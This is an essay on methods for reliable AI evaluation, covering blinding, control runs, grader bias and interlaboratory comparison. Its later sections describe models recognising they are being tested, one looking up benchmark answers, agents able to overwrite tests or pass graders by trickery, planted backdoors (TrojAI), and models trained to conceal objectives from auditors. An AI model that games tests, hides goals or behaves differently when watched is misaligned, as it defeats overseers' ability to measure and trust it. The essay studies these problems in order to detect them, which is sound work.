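Epoch AI published the number of problems it corrected and removed, and kept the old version's results available. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. In Zhai and colleagues' main results, the revision broke a tie but otherwise left the ranking of the seven models unchanged. In these two cases, the faulty items distorted claims about which model is best less than claims about how much models can do.

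HLE now exists in several versions, including Alibaba's revision and FutureHouse's smaller set of vetted biology and chemistry questions. HLE's makers pay people to report errors and have planned a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. A score on "Humanity's Last Exam" is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original text-only questions and 43.3% on Alibaba's revision.

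## Which blinding procedures from other sciences apply to AI evaluation?

Evaluators often find faults in a testbed or an answer key only because a result surprised them. Anthropic might never have found its container failures if its Terminal-Bench scores had matched the official leaderboard. *Blinding* means withholding information that could bias what people do. Physicists use it so that the result they expect can't influence how hard they look for errors, and medical researchers use it on patients and on the people who assess them.

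### Stopping when the result looks right

Analysts keep searching for mistakes while a result disagrees with their expectations, and stop once it agrees. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this *stopping bias* and think it is probably the most common bias in their field. Every correction may be right, but the remaining errors tend to be those that pushed the result in the expected direction.

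Measurements of the speed of light may be an example. Four results from 1930 to 1940 were all about 17 km/s too low. A later review of these experiments speculated that an investigator looks for errors "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!"

Klein and Roodman also examined more than 80 measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron. They divided each measurement's deviation from a reference value by its stated error, then squared the results and added them up. The total should be about 83 if the deviations are due only to chance. It was 131 when the reference was the average published before each measurement, and 250 when it was the modern value. Overall, the measurements were closer to what physicists believed at the time than to the values they accept today. Shared faults in technique could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove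 that anyone was biased.

Analysts can also bias a result through many small choices. Suppose 2,500 particle events go through ten selection rules in turn, and each rule should keep 90% of the events that reach it, leaving about 872. If an analyst who can see the result sets each rule so that it keeps 1% more events than it should, about 963 remain. The excess of 91 is about three times the chance variation (√872, or about 30), so it looks like a signal. Klein and Roodman admit that it would take some effort to bias all ten rules this much.

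An AI evaluator makes similar choices about prompts, time limits, faulty items and crashed runs. A company whose new model scores below the old one will probably check for crashes and wrong answer keys, and fixing these raises the score. It has less reason to look for tests that accept wrong answers after a record result.

### Hiding the result from the analyst

In 1932 Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector, so he asked his machinist to build the apparatus with an angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. Roodman explains in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that Dunnington measured the angle accurately only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. Until then he could correct errors without knowing whether a correction moved the result towards the value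 he expected.

Modern experiments usually hide the answer in software. The KTeV experiment, which measured a small difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter, had its program report

hidden value = ± (true value) + C

The program chose the sign and the constant C at random and hid both. C typically differed from zero by about 60 units, and the physicists hoped to measure the true value to within 1 or 2. While both were hidden, they could see that a correction had changed the result, but not whether the change was in the expected direction. They had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating their errors, and removed C only a week before announcing the result.

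In a search for a rare event, physicists can instead close off the part of the data where the event would appear, called the *signal box*. They set their selection rules and estimate the background (ordinary events that resemble the signal) from the data outside the box, then open the box. The first experiment to do this, E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found nothing in its box. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* describes a similar precaution in the search for the Higgs boson. After researchers saw hints of a particle in data collected up to the end of 2011, they closed off part of the new data.

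In particle physics, a signal box is the region of data that analysts keep hidden until they have fixed their methods. A held-out test set works the same way if the evaluator settles the harness and scoring rules on other items first. Evaluation software can also add a secret offset to each model's score. Suppose two models would score 72% and 70%, and the software adds 3.7 points to the first score and subtracts 2.1 from the second. The analyst sees 75.7% and 67.9%. If a longer time limit raises the first score by a point, the analyst can see the change but can't tell which model is really ahead.

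An analyst can easily discover the offset, though, by calculating the first model's score on items that every model solves, because the software will show 103.7%. Bernauer, Cline and colleagues (2023), in *Blinding for precision scattering experiments*, describe the same weakness in physics. Hiding the overall scale of a measurement rarely works in their field, because analysts can recover it from data where they already know the answer. Their own experiment, MUSE, instead hides randomly selected events, with a probability that depends on the particle's type, momentum and angle.

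MUSE's scheme protects honest analysts from bias and prevents anyone from releasing a result by accident. Bernauer and colleagues did not design it to stop someone determined to cheat. An AI evaluator who suspects deliberate manipulation needs to have someone else hold the data.

### Missed surprises and partial blinding

Blinding can make analysts miss something obvious. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who was looking for a rare decay of the pion, a subatomic particle. An earlier experiment had suggested it happened less than once in a million decays, so the team concentrated on removing background events. Then they heard that another laboratory had found it about a hundred times as often. They could have seen the signal in their own data on the first day.

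Blinding can also hide faults until the end of an analysis. *Blinding Strategies* (Loer, 2019) describes a search for dark matter in which physicists found too many events in a detector with a short-circuited electrode. After inspecting the result, they concluded that their background model had probably treated the electrode incorrectly.

Physicists also use several kinds of blinding, which Chekanov (2021) sorts into four types in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*. Type A, the strictest, forbids any change after the analysts see the hidden data. Type B permits later checks and changes, type C lets analysts look at a small part of the data first, and type D amounts to following standard selection rules while seeing all the data. Chekanov argues that strict blinding may slow discovery, and notes that physicists found the W boson, the gluon and the top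 quark without it. This is weak evidence because it leaves out the false discoveries that blinding prevented, which he admits are harder to count.

*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) describes partial blinding, in which analysts use a small, planned part of the data to find problems and choose their methods, then freeze the analysis and apply it to the rest. To claim a fully blind result, they must leave the first part out of the final calculation. Klein and Roodman add that analysts don't have to publish a blind result they know is wrong. They can correct it, as long as they report which changes they made after seeing the answer.

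Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind method works when people select events by inspecting them one at a time. This limit matters particularly for AI agents, because evaluators do much the same when they read transcripts for cheating and then decide which runs count. Evaluators can hide the model's name and final score from a reviewer, but the transcript often shows whether the agent succeeded.

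### Blinding in medicine

Junk and Lyons point out that particle physics has no double-blind experiments, because muons can't know how physicists are treating them. Medical trials need several kinds of protection because patients know things about their treatment.

*Allocation concealment* prevents doctors from seeing which treatment the next patient in a trial will get. Even if a computer assigns treatments at random, a doctor who knew the next assignment might hold back a very sick patient until the preferred treatment came up. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, distinguishes concealment, which protects the assignments until each patient has one, from blinding, which protects them afterwards. Concealment is always possible, but blinding sometimes isn't, for instance when the treatment is psychotherapy.

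*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide to planning trials, warns that staff can read a concealed assignment by holding a thin envelope up to the light. *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than 10% of trials still use sealed envelopes. A central office that gives out assignments by telephone is more secure.

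*Participant blinding* keeps patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, often by using a placebo. Patients who know may behave differently or report the improvement they expect. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which patients' own reports exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations when they knew their treatment.

*Outcome-assessor blinding* applies to the person who judges whether the patient has improved. The best way to measure its effect is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues found 21 trials that did this, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

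The odds ratio for each trial is the odds of failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the ratio from blinded assessors, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls. Their greater leniency towards treated patients made the treatment look better than it was.

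Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial. Changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have been enough to remove the difference between their estimates of the treatment effect.

Other studies disagree about the size of this bias. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatments, 1,153 in all. When assessors judged subjective outcomes, the ratio of effect estimates was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), which means no average difference. Because the blinded and unblinded trials were separate, they may have differed in other ways that hid a real effect of blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding.

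*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three studies that compared assessments within the same trials and found a ratio of 0.86. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) estimated the ratio at 0.69 for subjective outcomes. Some of these reviews draw on the same trials, so they aren't independent confirmations. The comparisons within trials are more convincing because the blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. They suggest a real bias in subjective judgements, but its size is uncertain.

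*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that unblinded assessors had a negligible effect when the analysis mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death. This suggests that blinding in AI evaluation matters most for graders who judge essays, advice or harmful content. A program that checks whether a number equals 12 will give the same mark whichever model produced the number.

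### Blind prediction of protein structures

In biology, the CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) contest hides the answers from competing teams. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have asked laboratories for proteins whose three-dimensional structures they have worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. The organisers release each protein's amino acid sequence, and teams predict its structure before the laboratory publishes it. Independent assessors then receive the predictions labelled with group numbers instead of names.

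The main score is the average of four percentages:

(P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

The score is the average of four percentages, which are the shares of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. A prediction with 50%, 75%, 90% and 97% scores 78. In 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and few people could suspect it of having memorised the answers.

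Like a forecasting question, a CASP target has an answer that nobody can look up. But the laboratory has often already measured the protein's structure, so the organisers can score predictions within months. Each round has only about a hundred proteins, and each protein can serve as a secret target only once. The measured structures can also contain errors, and similar proteins may already be in public databases.

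AI evaluators could use the same method wherever researchers finish work before they publish it. A chemistry laboratory could hold back its results for a few weeks while models predict them. The test items would have to come from many laboratories, since those from a single laboratory might over-represent the kinds of reaction it studies. Someone would also need to check that no early version of the results had appeared online.

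### Who is blinded in an AI test?

These procedures hide different things from different people, and an AI test may need several of them:

| Who is blinded | What they don't know | Closest precedent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The items or the labels | CASP | Leaks, or practice on similar items |
| Analyst | Which model has which score | Secret offset | Familiar scores or transcripts |
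| Grader | Which model wrote a response | Outcome-assessor blinding | Recognisable style |
| Model | That it is taking a test | Participant blinding | Evaluation awareness |

The enclave pilot was "double-blind" only in that each side kept information secret from the other. It was not double-blind in the medical sense, because the people marking the responses knew which model had written them.

Allocation concealment has a smaller role, because both models can answer every item, whereas a patient usually gets only one treatment. It matters when someone has to choose which runs to repeat. An engineer who knows which model crashed might blame the server for one model's crash and repeat the run, but count the other model's crash as a failure.

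### Graders who know or guess the author

An author's name can influence how reviewers judge a paper. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. When the paper carried only the laureate's name, 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting it, compared with 48% when it carried no name and 65% when it carried only the junior researcher's name. Graders who see the name of a famous AI model may make the same kind of allowance, though the effect could be much smaller because they mark responses against a guide.

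Even when names are removed, language models used as graders can favour an answer because of its position. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose the better of two similar answers, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 reached the same verdict 65% of the time, and an early version of Claude only 24%. Both favoured the answer that came first. These models are old and the answers were deliberately close in quality, so the figures don't apply to current graders. Evaluators can still run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer is chosen both times.

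Model graders may also prefer their own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, but they had too little data to be sure that this was self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of other models and people 73.5% of the time. When they trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew. A model can therefore favour its own responses even when they are anonymous. The simplest remedy is to use graders from developers with no model in the comparison.

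### Models that recognise a test

A patient who works out which pill is the placebo is no longer blinded, and neither is a model that recognises an evaluation. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for chance. The researchers asked the models to make this judgement, so the result measures how well they can recognise an evaluation, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

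*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports how often models mention being evaluated without being asked. During one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate of such mentions in the model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. The paper also presents evidence that awareness of being evaluated reduces covert misbehaviour, such as hiding information from the user.

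A model can seem to become safer without changing how it behaves in real use if it suspects more often that it is being tested. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test and never in the runs where it does. If the share of runs where it suspects a test rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to 7.9%. The true effect could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The 2% and 20.6% figures come from a single training run, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in released models.

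A model's awareness that it is being tested usually matters less in a test of ability, where the model is supposed to do its best. It can still distort the score if the model deliberately does badly, or if it identifies the test and looks up the answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp.

Researchers sometimes check the blinding of a medical trial by asking patients to guess which treatment they received. An AI evaluator can run a similar check by asking a separate copy of the model to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. If the copy does much better than chance, the test isn't realistic enough to show how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Evaluators have no equivalent of a placebo to keep a model from recognizing a test, so the most promising remedy is probably to build tests from real tasks.

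### A protocol for comparing two models

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two models writes better answers to 600 technical questions. The answers need expert judgement, and each model answers each question once. The procedure could run as follows:

1. **Register the analysis.** Before running either model, the evaluator deposits a dated plan with an outside registry. It names the model versions, harness, main measure and statistical test, and fixes the smallest difference that would matter.
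2. **Run a pilot.** The evaluator draws 60 questions at random and uses them to find faults in the harness and the marking guide. Everyone can see the models' names at this stage. The pilot questions don't count towards the result.
3. **Fix the rules for exclusions and failures.** For example, a server error earns one repeat, while running out of time counts as a wrong answer. The evaluator adds these rules to the registered plan and freezes the software.
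4. **Run the other 540 questions.** The software mixes the two models' runs in random order, so that a slow server is as likely to affect one as the other. An engineer who can't see the model's name or the answer decides whether a failure qualifies for a repeat.
5. **Code the responses.** A custodian who does no marking removes the names and gives every response its own random code. With one code per model, graders who liked the first few answers might favour that model in the rest.
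6. **Mark blind.** Two experts mark each response separately, and a third settles disagreements. They also guess which model wrote it.
7. **Test the analysis.** The analyst runs the program on the real marks with the models' names shuffled at random within each question. This reveals programming errors without showing who won.
8. **Unblind once.** The custodian releases the names, and the analyst runs the frozen program and publishes the result, whatever it is.

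Medical journals set a precedent for the first step by requiring researchers to register a trial before it begins. Klein and Roodman explain that the journals did this because some researchers had repeated drug trials until they got the result they wanted. For the last step, an evaluator could look to MUSE, where three people hold keys to the hidden data and two of them must agree before anyone can unblind it. The MUSE team also plans to reveal its least disputed measurements first, so that it can correct faults before it reaches the important ones. An AI evaluator could similarly reveal the results for two old models first.

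Suppose the first model alone is right on 62 of the 540 questions and the second alone on 41. The first leads by 21 questions, or 3.9 percentage points. The paired test used earlier for quantised models gives

z = (62 − 41)/√(62 + 41) = 2.07

This is just above 1.96, the usual significance threshold when either model could be better. But if someone who could see the result had found reasons to drop five of the questions that only the first model got right, z would have fallen to 1.62 and the lead would no longer have been significant. Because excluding those five questions, less than 1% of the test, would change the conclusion, the evaluator has to fix the exclusions before seeing the result.

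### Where the protocol breaks

The guesses in step 6 show whether the graders were blind. Across 1,080 responses, random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 1.5 points if the guesses are independent. A success rate of 60% would be clear evidence that something reveals which model wrote a response. The clue might be the model's style, such as frequent use of headings, or the response's quality, if graders assume that the better answer came from the more famous model.

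The custodian can remove some clues to which model wrote an answer by using a program that strips formatting and any mention of the model's name. Rewriting every answer in the same style would hide more, but the language model doing the rewriting may correct mistakes or introduce new ones. Rewriting would also remove differences in clarity that users care about. If style is part of what the test measures, the evaluator can't hide it and should use graders with no stake in either company.

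Analysts can lose their blinding too. A developer's staff know roughly what their own model scores and how it uses tools, so they may recognise it from a table of coded results. An outside analyst is less likely to recognise it, but may still identify a well-known agent from its transcripts.

Registering a plan can't prove that nobody ran the test earlier. A developer could register a comparison after using the same questions to choose its best variant. The plan is more credible if an independent evaluator holds the questions and the developer has never received a score on them.

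A blind comparison can give a false result even when everyone follows the protocol, for example if the provider cuts one model's answers short or the marking guide contains an error. The evaluator should then correct the fault and publish both the original and corrected results, with a note of what changed after unblinding.

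## How can a test be checked before its scores are trusted?

Blinding stops people from steering a result, but it can't show that the test works. Laboratories check this with *control runs*, for which they already know the correct result. A laboratory that tests swabs for a virus also tests a tube of pure water (the negative control) and a sample known to contain the virus (the positive control). If the water tests positive, something has contaminated the equipment. If the positive control tests negative, the test can't detect the virus. Either way, the laboratory discards the whole batch, including results that looked reasonable.

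### Three controls for an AI test

An evaluator can run similar controls on a benchmark:

| Control | Laboratory counterpart | Expected score | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing or acts at random | Negative control | Zero, or the rate from guessing | The grader rewards something other than the task |
| A reference solution | Positive control | 100% | A wrong label, an impossible task or a broken testbed |
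| A model that sees the answer options but not the question | A sample with only the substance of interest removed | The rate from guessing | Clues in the options, or memorised items |

The first two checks take little compute because neither needs a language model. Even so, some widely used benchmarks would have failed them at release.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test of agents. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. The researchers built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from these conditions, along with a part on how benchmark makers report results, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws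 in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting.

An agent that returned only empty responses exposed a fault in τ-bench, where agents act as customer service staff for an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts these as solved if the agent leaves the customer database unchanged. They make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The empty-response agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

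The fault could add at most 38 points to any score, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as overestimating performance by 38%. The GPT-4o agent's total was 35%, so it can't have gained 38 points. Leaving the database alone is also the right outcome for an impossible request, but the grader can't distinguish an agent that read the ticket rules and refused from one that did nothing. Requiring an explanation, or scoring the impossible tasks separately, would help.

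The checklist led to several other faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high for correctness |
| WebArena | The grading accepts some empty or padded answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

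SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the files and replace them without the password, for example with a test that only checks whether 1 equals 1. The OSWorld figure of 28% is 13 of 46, so, like the τ-bench figure, it is the largest effect possible. A positive control would catch OSWorld tasks that worked when the benchmark came out but later broke, provided the evaluator reran it regularly.

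Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. In one attack, the agent tells a website's database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then times the reply. The grader only checked the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by putting the command in a part of its request that the database would never run. This raised scores by 32.5%. In another attack, agents were supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server. They passed every time in trial runs, which made the researchers suspicious. The agents could reach the server themselves, and closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

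Passing these controls is only a minimum. A reference solution shows that the grader accepts one correct answer, but it may still reject others, as happened with working Pylint solutions that used a different function name. Even if the grader fails a do-nothing agent, it might accept a clever wrong solution. Evaluators can also test the grader on several correct solutions written by different people and several wrong ones that resemble likely mistakes.

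### Withholding the question

The third control has a longer history in language research. In natural language inference, a system classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was given only the second sentence (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It was right about 67% of the time on the benchmark SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues. For example, they often wrote a contradiction by adding a negative word such as "nobody".

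An evaluator can check a multiple-choice test by giving a language model the answer options without the questions. On 400 items with four options each, guessing would average 25% with a standard error of 2.2 points, so a score of 30% or more would be unlikely by chance. Such a score could mean that the options contain clues, such as a correct answer that is longer than the others, or that the model recognised the options from its training data. Testing the model on newly written items in the same style would help separate the two explanations, because those items would contain the same clues but would not be in the training data.

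### Blind injection in physics

A control run tests the equipment, but the people running it usually know it is a control. They may look harder at a sample they know contains something. In *blind injection*, a small team secretly adds a false signal to an experiment to see whether everyone else finds it.

Gravitational-wave researchers tested whether they could detect a signal by moving the mirrors of their detectors as a passing wave would. In September 2010, the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded what looked like two dense stars or black holes merging. Analysts worked on it for months, estimated that noise alone would produce such an event about once in 7,000 years, and drafted a paper. In March 2011, the organisers revealed that they had injected the signal. In an earlier test in 2007, analysts noticed the injected signal but didn't think it was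 strong enough to claim a discovery.

The LUX dark matter experiment used a related method called *salting*. The team added artificial events, made from calibration data, to the real data and removed them only at the end. Analysts couldn't tell which candidate events were real, so salting also served as a form of blinding.

One successful injection shows that an analysis can find a signal, but gives little evidence of how often it would. If the analysts find 45 of 50 injected signals, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 78% to 97%, and this applies only to signals like the injected ones. An AI evaluator could test transcript review the same way, by mixing 50 doctored transcripts, each with a known case of cheating, into the ordinary queue. The share that reviewers missed would estimate the share of real cheating they miss, provided the doctored cases resembled real ones.

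### Hidden backdoors as test items

AI researchers use a similar method to test tools that inspect models. They build a model with a *planted property*, such as a concealed behaviour, and see whether the tool finds it. The largest programme of this kind was TrojAI. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded it, and NIST ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

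The planted property was a *backdoor*, also called a trojan, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. An image classifier might work normally except when a certain sticker appears in the picture. Over the programme, the testers built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half. Each model was a test item, and its hidden label was whether it had a backdoor.

For each round, the testers usually divided the models into a public training set, a hidden test set and a hidden holdout set. In the June 2020 round, these sets contained 1,000, 100 and 100 models. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, at most about once every 12 hours, and NIST ran them on isolated machines with no network connection. The testers used the holdout set to check for adaptive overfitting to the test set.

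Reese and colleagues compared detectors' test and holdout scores for a round of image classifiers in February 2021. In the examples they show, detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout, so repeated submissions don't seem to have inflated the test scores. A bigger problem was that detectors often failed on models from a different round. One team did well on its own round but poorly on the rounds before and after it, although all three consisted of image classifiers.

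The first scoring rule also led teams to spend much of their time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. Each detector gave a probability p that a model had a backdoor, and the penalty for a clean model was −ln(1 − p). That penalty was 0.69 for a p of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99 and infinite for 1, so teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. NIST later made AUROC the main measure because it depends only on how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

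### Does the planted property resemble a real one?

TrojAI's labels reliably recorded what the testers had planted in a model, but were less reliable about anything else it contained. Clean models sometimes learned harmful shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. If an attacker could exploit such a shortcut, a detector that flags the model has found a real weakness, but the flag counts as a false alarm under the answer key.

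The backdoors were also unusually strong. In a language model round of April 2024, the testers accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The best detectors from four teams ranked all the test models perfectly. When the testers ran the same detectors on 12 rejected models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In a question-answering round, however, the median drop in AUROC on weaker backdoors was less than 0.05. The language model round's original test set had only 12 models, so its perfect scores and the size of its drop are imprecise.

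The method of planting a backdoor also affected the scores. In a separate experiment on language models, Reese and colleagues trained probes to recognise when a backdoor was active. The probes' best AUROC averaged 0.998 when the examples used to plant the backdoor had put the unwanted response directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response appeared at a random later point. A developer could therefore seem to improve a detection tool just by testing it on models with the first kind of backdoor.

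When testers make many backdoored models by fine-tuning (further training) one original, a detector can compare each model with the original and inspect the difference. Partly to prevent this, NIST trained models from scratch where it could. Training large language models from scratch was too expensive, so it fine-tuned all of those.

### Searching for a concealed objective

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with human investigators in 2025. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a model's responses during training, even where those scores were wrong. The model had learned about the scoring errors from invented documents, and it didn't readily reveal its objective. Four teams investigated it without knowing what it had been trained to do.

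Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, without access to its weights or training data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) points out that the successful methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can interpret. The experiment showed that skilled investigators can find at least one concealed objective, but it can't establish a success rate because it covered only one model and four teams. Even if the teams had worked under identical conditions, the 95% confidence interval for three successes out of four would run from 19% to 99%.

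Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark, *AuditBench*, from 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. They trained the models not to disclose their behaviour when asked directly, then had an AI agent investigate each model with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation.

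Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of it. Better training against confession made models even harder to audit. A single success rate for an auditing tool is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what mix of models it was tested on.

### Traces of narrow training

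Researchers usually plant a property in a model by training it briefly on one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this training can leave a trace in the model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. They examined 33 such models, whose planted properties included false beliefs about baking, a habit of giving risky financial advice and a love of cats.

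Their method needs the model from before the extra training as well as the one from after it. They ran both on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and recorded the activations for each of the first five tokens, halfway through the network. For each position, they calculated the average difference

δ = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

They then interpreted δ by converting it into the words it most resembled, which for one baking model included "Culinary". They also added a multiple of δ to the trained model's activations while the model generated text, a technique called *steering*. The resulting text resembled the training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice would bring up high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista.

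To measure how much this revealed, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the training had been for. Another model marked its answers from 1 to 5:

| Information the agent had | Found the broad objective (2 or more) | Found most details (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Traces and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
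| 50 prompts and no traces | 39% | 1% |

A property that arose naturally in a language model might not leave such an obvious trace. Training on a moderately narrow field left weaker traces that the researchers could still partly detect, but they found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. A detection tool that relies on obvious traces could therefore score well on planted properties and miss a natural one.

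Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by always leaning slightly towards baking, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced only the part of the activations that lay along δ with its value from before training. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three, as expected if leaning towards baking helps only with text about baking. The third model's activations had changed so much overall that its result was hard to interpret.

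### Making planted properties harder to find

The simplest remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about the planted facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding even one ordinary document for every ten about the planted facts considerably reduced the traces. When there were equal numbers of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 for any model.

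Mixing in ordinary text can also weaken the property itself. In one small Llama model, the smallest amount of ordinary text removed the traces, but the training also instilled the false facts less strongly. Using fewer training documents had a similar effect. If a tool then finds nothing, the tester has to check that the property was still strong enough to detect, just as a laboratory checks that its positive control contains enough virus.

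*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes broader checks for *model organisms*, which are models with a planted property. A model organism should reliably show the planted behaviour and keep the abilities it had before. The paper also looks at whether the model's written reasoning and activations remain natural. According to its survey of earlier work, Anthropic's auditing experiment and *AuditBench* report only how often the planted behaviour appears. *AuditBench* compares ways of planting a property, but doesn't report whether its models' activations are natural. *The Model Organism Lottery* argues that the results of interpretability methods depend strongly on how researchers trained the model organism.

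Testers could also borrow the sham control from medicine, where some patients undergo a procedure with the active part left out. They would give a second model the same amount of narrow training on a harmless subject. If the tool flags this model as often as the one with the concealed behaviour, it is detecting the training rather than the behaviour. This check would not show how the tool performs on properties that nobody planted.

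### Comparing laboratories

A laboratory can pass its own controls and still get a different answer from everyone else. In *proficiency testing*, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. The usual measure is

z = (x − X)/σ

where x is one laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, while a value beyond 3 in either direction calls for an investigation.

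Five evaluators might run the same agent on the same 500 tasks and report 72%, 71%, 70%, 71% and 65%. If the accepted value is the median, 71%, and σ is 1.5 points, roughly the typical variation between repeated runs of a coding agent, then the last evaluator's z-score is −4, and something in its testbed is probably different. To narrow down the fault, the organiser could send everyone the same stored responses to mark. If the last evaluator's marks agree with the others', the fault is in how it runs the agent, not in its grader.

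Agreement among the five doesn't prove the accepted value is right, because they could all be using the same faulty answer key. Chemists deal with this by sending out samples whose contents they have established independently. AI evaluators could do the same with responses that experts have already marked, or with a model deliberately given a known property.

Government institutes have begun to compare their methods. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has members in nine countries and the European Union. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and several languages. The participants reported that small differences in method and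 in how the model had been optimised to run could affect results. The exercise was a pilot to work out methods, so it gives little evidence of how much the institutes would disagree in a full evaluation.

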